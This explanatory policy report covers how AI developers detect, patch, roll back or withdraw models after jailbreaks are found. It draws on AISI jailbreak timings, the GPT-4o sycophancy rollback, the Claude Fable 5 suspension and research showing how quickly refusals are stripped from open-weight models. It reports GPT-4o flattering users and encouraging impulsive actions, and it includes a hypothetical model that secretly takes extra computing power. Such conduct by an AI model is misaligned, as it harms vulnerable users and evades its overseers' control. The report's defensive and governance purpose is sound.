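The best independent evidence on skilled attackers comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures how long its own specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, and finds that getting help with biological misuse took 40 times as long with the newer one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the testing team, gives the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one.

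This is real progress, though part of the increase may come from blocking a single attack. The specialists broke the older model with a method that was already public and that its developer could in principle have blocked. The protection is also narrow. On one model, Davies reports that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to five hours. He attributes most of the progress to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers, because smarter models were only slightly harder to break. A developer that stops this work therefore cannot expect its next model to be much harder to break.

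AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. In 2026, it examined the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including requests in tasks where the model acts over several steps. Finding it took six hours of expert work, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether it worked. The six hours do not show a decline from the earlier seven, because the earlier figure concerned biology.

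Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published the results of its final classifier system, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, presents the two events as a defensive advance followed quickly by a stronger attack. Davies had described the same pattern in his talk and expected it to continue, with attacks becoming more complex as defences improved.

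Developers can make such tests more demanding by sharing information with the testers. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it showed government testers the scores its classifiers gave to their attempts, so that they could refine their attacks. It also kept in daily contact with them during critical periods. Ordinary attackers do not see these scores and would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses.

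### What each day of delay costs

Exposure, the expected number of successful misuses, depends on how quickly a developer finds and fixes a failure as well as on how good the fix is. A simple formula combines the two:

E = a·s0·(d + f) + a·s1·(T − d − f)

Here E is exposure and a is the number of attempts a day. The success rate is s0 before the fix and s1 after it. The developer takes d days to detect the failure and f days to fix it, and T is the whole period in days. The first part of the formula is the number of successes before the fix, and the second is the number after it.

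Suppose people make 100 attempts a day to bypass a hosted model's safeguards, and 20% succeed. The developer takes 17 days to detect and fix the problem, after which 0.2% succeed. Over a year, there would be 340 successes before the fix and about 70 after, roughly 410 in total, compared with 7,300 without a fix.

The fix in this example makes success 100 times less likely, a reduction between those Peng and colleagues found for modified and familiar attacks. Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions affect the result most.

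| Case | Successes in a year |
|---|---|
| No fix | 7,300 |
| Fix after 17 days, success rate falls 100-fold | About 410 |
| Fix after 17 days, success rate falls to zero | 340 |
| Fix after 8.5 days, success rate falls 100-fold | About 240 |
| Fix after 17 days, success rate falls 15-fold | About 800 |
| Fix after 47 days, success rate falls 100-fold | About 1,000 |
| An equally effective new jailbreak every three months, with a fix after 17 days each time | About 1,420 |

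Once a fix is reasonably good, working faster helps more than perfecting it. Halving the delay prevents about 170 successes, compared with 70 for a perfect fix. But a fix that attackers can partly evade by modifying their jailbreak, like the one with a 15-fold effect, nearly doubles the total number of successes. A developer that quickly patches only the exact wording it has seen could therefore lose most of the benefit of speed.

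The case with a 47-day delay adds a month-long shadow deployment to the original 17 days. That might be sensible for a new system, but for an urgent patch it would more than double the number of successes. Developers can shorten the trial or put a rough measure in place while it runs. If detection took ten of the original 17 days, and the developer then added a prompt instruction that halved the success rate for the remaining seven, this would prevent 70 successes, about as many as making the final fix perfect would.

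Real attacks will not follow the formula exactly. Attempts may rise sharply when someone posts a jailbreak online, in which case delays in the first days after publication do the most harm. The success rate after a fix may also rise gradually, as it did for the detector that Piet and colleagues studied without updating it. Repeated discoveries are probably the most realistic complication, because AISI keeps finding new jailbreaks. In the case with four discoveries a year, more than 95% of successful attacks happen while the developer is still detecting or fixing a problem.

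The formula also counts every success equally, even though 340 scam messages do far less damage than 340 sets of usable instructions for a biological weapon. Peng and colleagues expect rapid repair to work best when each failure does little harm or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to succeed, because the developer then has time to act. They warn that rapid repair alone may not be enough where a single answer could cause a disaster, and the safeguards would have to work from the first day.

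## Restricting, rolling back and withdrawing a hosted model

A developer may discover a dangerous failure before it has a patch, or find that no patch is good enough. If the model is hosted, the developer can limit who uses it or what it can do while working on the problem. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these options into five groups. Its framework covers only hosted models. The last column of the table gives the likely downside for legitimate users.

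| Correction | Examples | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block an account or a group, or admit only customers on an approved list | People outside the list lose access, along with anyone blocked by mistake |
| Limits on volume | Cap requests per hour, the number of users or the number of applications | Heavy users and automated tools slow down or stop |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can take in, stop customers from training it further | Some ordinary tasks fail |
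| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or stop the model from browsing the web and operating other software | Products that rely on those functions break |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its machines, or delete it | Everyone loses the model |

The right restriction depends on how the harm happens. A cap on requests can slow a disinformation campaign, which needs a lot of text, but does little against someone who needs a single answer about a pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering the model's answers in that case.

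Developers can also combine corrections. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company considers limiting access to approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

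### What a developer needs to prepare

Customers need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, in case the model becomes unavailable. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to require fallback plans in their contracts, especially where an interruption could endanger people. They add that for some decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, limiting the role of AI in the first place may be safer than relying on a backup.

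The developer also has to decide in advance what evidence would justify each correction. For example, it might call an emergency meeting if it found evidence that someone had used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It could then keep the model running for approved critical services and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had solved the problem.

Someone must have the authority to act at any hour. In another of the paper's scenarios, the head of a security team shuts down a misbehaving model at around five in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep, because the response plan allows it. The paper compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. Classifiers already block answers automatically, but automatic shutdown is riskier because a false alarm would cut everyone off from a working model.

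Notice should go first to the customers who could suffer most, such as companies running mental health services, and later to individual subscribers. A developer that has promised minimum uptime may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model early, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions in contracts for emergencies. They also want any partner that holds a copy of the weights to agree to follow the developer's corrections.

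### Why developers hesitate

Withdrawing a model breaks the products that customers have built on it. Some of those customers will move to a competitor, and some may sue. The disruption is greater the longer the model has been available. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, few customers could have come to depend on either model in that time.

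Competition makes the decision harder. A cautious company loses revenue while a less cautious one continues to sell a similar model, and an open-weight model may soon offer the same capability. As one remedy, the paper suggests a shared fund, like those shipowners use to cover large losses, to compensate developers that have to withdraw a model. The fund would need rules to stop members from taking more risks because others share the cost.

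The paper is a 2023 planning guide based largely on practice in other industries, so it cannot show how often developers hesitate or how well its advice works. Two later cases give some evidence of how quickly a developer can act.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could harm people already in distress.

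OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The episode ended about four days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, so even a fast rollback came after a great many conversations.

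OpenAI traced the problem to several training changes that had each looked like an improvement. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy, partly because none of those required before launch measured it. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but it judged that trial partly by their thumbs-up ratings and preferences, and a model trained to win approval was likely to do well on these. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the measurements looked good.

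The system prompt may have been another cause. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback and found wording that could have encouraged flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency measure, so a difference between the versions does not show that the old wording caused the problem.

OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour, including deception and unreliability, could stop a launch even if the measurements looked good. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates.

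The rollback worked because OpenAI still had an earlier version that behaved acceptably. It would not have helped if the earlier version had shared the flaw.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Amazon's chief executive told senior US officials about the finding.

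On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to cut off access to two models, including Fable 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those among its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

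Willison (2026), a software blogger, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. A source quoted by IBTimes UK said that Anthropic had been given 90 minutes. If so, the company either missed the deadline or got an extension. Anthropic still withdrew the model within a few hours, even though it said it had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people.

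Willison's script received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, but the service did not switch the request automatically. Any customer's software without its own fallback would have stopped working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to look for programs that used Fable 5 indirectly, for instance by automatically adopting the latest model. It also warned that a replacement might need its own review before handling a customer's data.

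The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or remove the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled a cyberweapon. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new launches in the industry.

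On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, almost three weeks after the suspension. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there.

### What the fix achieved and what the order required

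Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may reveal something, but too little to help an attacker. As with any patch, success against the reported technique is weak evidence of success against modified versions or other techniques.

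The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both versions extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, but it gives little idea of how much the new classifier improved the safeguards.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often, particularly in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Because of this safety margin, a user who gets slightly past a classifier will usually reach only low-risk material, and Anthropic believes Amazon's technique did no more than that. The company promised to reduce the new classifier's false alarms but did not say how many there were, so nobody outside Anthropic can judge whether the improvement justifies them.

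When the classifier flags a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead of letting Fable 5 answer. A programmer with an innocent question will usually still get help, though from a weaker model. Opus 4.8 could reproduce Amazon's demonstration in Anthropic's own tests, so this arrangement does more to keep people from misusing Fable 5's more advanced skills than to prevent the behaviour that Amazon reported.

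The order itself demanded something else, a licence before foreign nationals could have access to the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the Commerce letter containing the order, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. As CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the letter did not order a general shutdown. Even a perfect classifier would not have removed the need for a licence, but Anthropic could have complied by blocking foreigners and leaving the bypass open to Americans if it had been able to check nationality.

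The fix probably helped persuade the government to lift the controls, because Anthropic worked on it closely with officials. But it may not have been the only reason. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for research. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson said officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak. If it was one of their concerns, a new classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it.

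The dispute also showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic would start temporary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. The draft could make responses more predictable, but it does not settle who decides when a company and a government score the same jailbreak differently.

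### Who can order a withdrawal

A developer can withdraw its own hosted model, and a cloud company can stop running it. Governments have fewer established powers, and the Fable 5 order tested one of them for the first time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without consulting the public. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

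It is doubtful that this power covers a hosted model. Export law controls the release of technology to foreigners, and giving a foreigner a model's weights would probably count as a release. But a user of a hosted model receives only its answers. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and does not normally regard potential access to a technology as a release. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The essay argues against this because, under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can work out some of the original code from it.

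Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks some answers, such as those that help build tools for cyberattacks, could themselves count as controlled technology, but he doubts that this would justify cutting off all foreign users if Anthropic's filters worked. He also points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not go that far.

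A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. According to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for such decisions. Anthropic does not oppose the government having this power in principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

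Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different kinds of task. *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can ask for measures against a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The clause on withdrawal doesn't include this condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, as all measures under the article must be.

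Withdrawal would probably come late in the process. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions. If these fail, it can demand information, evaluate the model itself and require changes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's AI Office may also open a formal dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Although the law uses the word "requests", the Commission can fine providers, wherever they are based, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

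This procedure gives a developer more opportunity to answer the evidence than Anthropic had in June, but it may be too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using. The power applies only to the EU market, so a model withdrawn there could remain available elsewhere. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have. The two differ little for a hosted model, because customers lose the model as soon as the provider closes access.

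Other EU laws can apply to services that use a model. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, after manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool appeared on the site. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also notes that from 2 December the EU will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

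Several laws make developers report incidents, which can help a government decide whether to act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in different jurisdictions. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets a limit of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. China's guidelines divide incidents into four levels of severity and ask providers to prepare their response in advance. As the paper describes them, these rules cover planning and reporting, and do not give officials a separate power to take a model offline.

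### Older versions left online

Removing or repairing one version does not help much if attackers can switch to another. O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe a full withdrawal as covering earlier versions too, when the developer does not know whether reverting to one would solve the problem. In one scenario, a company finds that its model has secretly taken over extra computing power. The company also keeps earlier models offline until it has tested them for the same tendency.

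Developers have good reasons to keep older versions running. Businesses that have tested their products with a particular version may not want to switch, and a withdrawn model needs a replacement. But an older version may lack newer protections, as in Anthropic's bird flu case.

A small amount of traffic to an older version can undo much of a repair. In the earlier example, a patch cut the success rate from 20% to 0.2% on 100 attempts a day, which left about one success every five days. If ten of those daily attempts move to an older version where 20% still succeed, successes will rise to about two a day, roughly 11 times as many as with the patch alone. The older model may be less capable, in which case each success will probably do less harm.

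To prevent this, the developer can add the new classifiers to its older models. It can also limit old versions to customers who depend on them, or set a date to retire them. The fallback model needs particular care. Under Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 receives the requests that a classifier has flagged as suspicious, so weak safeguards there would matter more than on an older model that handles only ordinary traffic.

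## What stops working when weights are distributed

A developer can take a version of a hosted model offline, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's models. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If OpenAI deleted its page there, every existing copy would still work.

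### Monitoring, filters and bans

A model running on someone's own computer sends nothing back to its developer and does not need an internet connection. Tse and colleagues note that the developer therefore cannot notice patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. A host can add a hidden mark to the text and images its model produces, which can help social networks and fact-checkers identify them as AI-generated, but a person running the model locally can leave the mark out.

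Developers can still gather some indirect evidence by studying misuse of similar hosted models, examining the altered copies that people publish, and exchanging warnings with other companies. Researchers may also find flaws in the model sooner, because any of them can examine the weights without asking permission. The developer may then know about a weakness but not whether anyone is exploiting it.

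Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can switch off its filters, but publishing a classifier along with the weights can still be worthwhile. Honest companies have less to build, and Tse and colleagues expect such filters to prevent some accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers.

A developer cannot ban someone from using released weights, because there is no account to close. The nearest substitute is a licence that forbids certain uses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes such restrictions as hard to enforce and easy for malicious users to ignore. A developer would first have to find out about the violation. It might then have trouble in court, because these licences rely on copyright, and *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes it as unclear whether copyright covers models.

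Many developers do not try to restrict use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models had permissive licences. The most common licence, Apache 2.0, grants rights too broad to allow limits on use. Only about a fifth of the 500 models had an acceptable-use policy.

### How easily refusals come off

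Journalists stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, using a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. The tool's developer said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own before launch.

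In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism reports that the 27 models tested fully refused 57% of requests for help with terrorism. Two models that outsiders had altered to remove their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3, an open-weight model with its safeguards intact, was among the safest tested. A developer can therefore release a model that refuses well but cannot ensure that it continues to do so.

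A model that complies with a request may still give a confident but wrong answer, which does not help an attacker. Hadley notes that removing refusals can make a model perform worse, and that the results are uncertain for the largest models. The test was also a small pilot, with one question and one answer at a time.

Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own business could therefore weaken the model's safeguards without noticing.

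People who hold the weights can use the same methods that remove safeguards to change other trained behaviour, including faults that many users would want fixed but the original developer will not fix. Nous Research, a Texas company, retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B because it avoided or distorted sensitive subjects such as the 1989 killings in Beijing. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1% in the company's own evaluation. Nous Research called the cost insignificant compared with that of the original training.

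### Counting the altered models

The number of altered models on Hugging Face has grown quickly. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (NPR, via WXXI News, May 2026) reports over 6,000 made with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, based on several tags that people use for models without safeguards. The two counts cover different things, so the small difference between them is a poor measure of growth since May.

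*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a broader search that found almost twice as many repositories (pages that each hold one set of files) connected with removing safeguards, 12,360 in total. The search used keywords in several languages, covered everything published by 15 prolific producers, and relied on a language model to sort the results. Only 3,471 of the repositories contained an original altered model. The others included compressed copies, mixtures of several models, and datasets. The paper also identifies 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended an altered model.

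Counts of "uncensored" models depend heavily on the definition used. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 of them, with new ones rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. But the most downloaded model on its list, with 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is the developer's own release, not a copy with its safeguards removed.

Download figures are even less reliable. The developer of the tool that the Financial Times tested said people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had 13 million downloads in total. Both numbers are his own, but if they are right, these models together had about as many downloads as gpt-oss-120b gets in a little over four months.

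### From downloads to harm

None of these figures measures harm. One person may download a model many times, and another may download it and never run it. Some users have good reasons to want a model that never refuses. Security researchers use altered models to imitate attackers, and the police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Other users want pornography, or are tired of over-refusal. The counts could also understate availability, because they leave out private copies and models shared on other sites.

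Evidence of actual misuse is patchy. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that NPR cites, says someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, but such a claim is weak evidence. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson report a stronger case from the security company CrowdStrike, which said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Ding and Anderson do not say whether the hackers had altered the model, so the case is better evidence about open weights than about the removal of safeguards.

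Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases involved at least 11 tools, and Hadley does not separate open-weight models from hosted ones. The clearest evidence of widespread harm concerns image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

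### Why a safer version is only an offer

A developer that finds a flaw in published weights can publish a better version, but Tse and colleagues point out that the fix works only if the people who build on the model adopt it. People who misuse the model have the strongest reason to keep the old version. A company may also keep it because it has already tested its product with that version and sees no reason to repeat the work, or because the new version is worse at its particular task.

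A fix also does not reach derivatives, the models already built from the old version. Anyone who trained the old version further on medical records, for example, has to repeat that training on the new version to get the fix. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that the most popular kind of derivative, made by further training on examples of good answers, accounts for 21% of model downloads on Hugging Face.

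Stability AI struggled to persuade users to accept a safer version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in November 2022. It had removed sexual images from the training data for version 2. According to Fortune (2022), its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to prevent the model from generating either children or pornography. The Decoder reported that users protested, and that Mostaque said they could train the new model on sexual images themselves. They could also keep using version 1.5, whose weights were already public. These reports describe the first reactions, so they do not show how many people stayed with the older version.

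The earlier exposure example can show what such a choice might cost. People made 100 attempts a day to bypass a model's safeguards, and 20% succeeded until the developer fixed the problem after 17 days. After that, 0.2% succeeded. For an open-weight model, let q be the share of attempts that stay on the old copy after the fix. The formula becomes:

E = a·s0·(d + f) + a·[q·s0 + (1 − q)·s1]·(T − d − f)

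The other symbols have the same meaning as before. The first part does not change, because everyone uses the flawed version until there is a fix. In the second part, attempts on the old copy still succeed at the original rate, s0.

| Share of attempts that stay on the old copy | Successes in a year |
|---|---|
| None, as on a hosted service | About 410 |
| 10% | About 1,100 |
| Half | About 3,850 |
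| All | 7,300 |

If all attempts use the old copy, the patch has no effect. Each additional 1% of attempts that use the old copy adds about 69 successes a year, almost as many as get past the patch in a year on a hosted service where everyone has the new version.

The table assumes that people use the old copy as the developer released it. If half of the attempts moved to an altered copy that complied 89% of the time, as one did in Hadley's test, there would be about 15,900 successes, though some of the answers might be of lower quality.

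Counting only one year also understates the difference. Over five years, with half of the attempts made on the old copy, about 18,600 attempts would succeed, compared with about 700 on the hosted service. In practice, attempts on the old copy would probably decline as better models appeared, but an attacker who found it good enough could keep using it.

### How use restrictions disappear from derivatives

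Rules on acceptable use could in principle follow a model into its derivatives, even though patches do not. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens, using information collected in October 2025 on 2.14 million Hugging Face repositories. The study traced which models people had made from which, identified 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use, and followed 133,812 of their descendants.

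The share of descendant models that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps, where a step is one round of modification, such as further training or compression. At that rate, about one in eight models would still display a restriction after four steps.

Xu and colleagues also asked how often an outsider could tell from public information which rules applied. This was possible for only 38% of models one step from the original. The share varied over the next few steps, sometimes exceeding half, and fell to 9% at seven steps. The researchers define the "governance horizon" as the point at which at least 80% of models lack enough public evidence for a judgement.

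The loss at the first step probably matters more than the seven-step limit, because few people use models that far from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been modified two or more times. Restrictions also disappear when developers build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) found that 0.4% of licences with specific limits on use survived that stage, compared with 91.9% of permissive licences.

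Restrictions disappear easily because anyone who publishes a derivative automatically passes on the model's abilities, which are in the weights, but has to restate the restrictions, which are written on a web page or in a licence file. Mixing models adds another difficulty, since a model with both restricted and unrestricted parents was somewhat more likely to have a permissive licence than one whose parents all had restrictions (6.6% compared with 4.5%).

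Ordinary software handles this better. Xu and colleagues examined Python software packages, which list the other packages they depend on in a form that computers can read. The packages' licences became less restrictive over the first two steps, then levelled off.

Hugging Face could help by requiring a licence statement for every model. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, applying this rule to 75% of the models with missing information extended the horizon from seven steps to about 20. A weaker rule, under which a derivative inherited its parent's licence, had no effect when it covered less than half of those models. Many model families contain no stated licence for a derivative to inherit.

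These results concern public records. When the text of a legal obligation disappears, it mainly hurts honest companies, which may be unable to find out what rules they are supposed to follow. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the obligation itself ends, and a visible restriction would not stop a criminal.

### Who can still act

Honest companies are the users most likely to install a developer's corrections. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, businesses can be expected to follow the terms of open-weight licences because breaking them carries legal risk. Many will probably install a safer version for similar reasons, particularly if the old one has a known flaw. Such corrections therefore help prevent accidents more than deliberate misuse.

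Websites that distribute models can remove dangerous ones, and occasionally have. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face took down models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023, citing the licence of the underlying project. A platform can thus enforce terms that a developer could not enforce on its own, though these removals concerned political speech more than safety. More recently, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that many similar ones remained in November 2026.

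Platforms also have to decide what counts as dangerous. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports illegal attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code is useful for education and security research. By that standard, a tool for altering models may be acceptable even if some of its users are criminals. The developer of one such tool has said he is working to keep it available if platforms start removing altered models.

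Critics disagree about how much removal would achieve. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that people need somewhere to get the weights or run them, that governments can regulate both the sharing platforms and the large cloud companies, and that banned models would then move underground, where fewer people would want them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against this kind of proposal on the grounds that closing access only moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

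Both arguments have some merit. Removing a model from public websites makes it harder for casual users to find, and the largest models are difficult to run without a big data centre. A small model that fits on a laptop is much easier to pass around privately. Removing altered models from public websites would also make them harder for researchers to count.

Companies that run open-weight models for others have more control than platforms that only distribute the files. They can filter requests, close accounts, and install a new version for all their customers at once. Hadley thinks they should also check customers who run altered models on a large scale. But hosting does not guarantee safeguards. In September 2026, SC Media reported that a company had started selling online access to altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3. Z.AI had released that model's weights a month earlier, after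 a careful staged rollout. The company selling access says its service helps defenders test their systems against realistic attacks.

The value of these controls depends partly on how much open-weight use goes through hosting companies. Download counts do not measure this, because a hosting company may serve thousands of people from a single download. Hadley writes that use is moving steadily towards local and private machines, but gives no figure. The largest models are expensive to run, which encourages people to use hosting companies instead.

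Even a reliable figure for ordinary use would be a poor guide to misuse, because attackers can choose where to run a model. Suppose hosting companies with good filters handled 90% of all open-weight use. People planning a crime could still do most of their work elsewhere, and the result in the exposure example depends on how much of their use is filtered.

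## What can stand in for later updates when weights are distributed

A developer that publishes weights can make up for the lack of later updates by building stronger protection into the model before release, or by distributing the model in a form that leaves the developer some control over the copies.

In the earlier exposure example, the hosted model faced 100 attempts a day with a 20% success rate before the fix, which led to about 410 successes in a year. To match that, an open-weight model that never receives a fix would need built-in protection strong enough to keep the success rate at about 1.1% from the first day, roughly 18 times lower than the hosted model's initial 20%. Over five years, the rate would have to be about 0.4%, or 52 times lower. If attackers found four new jailbreaks for the hosted model each year, the target would be easier to reach, at a constant rate of 3.9%. In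 each case, the protection also has to hold up against people who can change the weights.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Most safeguards suppress something the model has already learned, and a little further training can bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the material. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text with most material related to biological threats removed.

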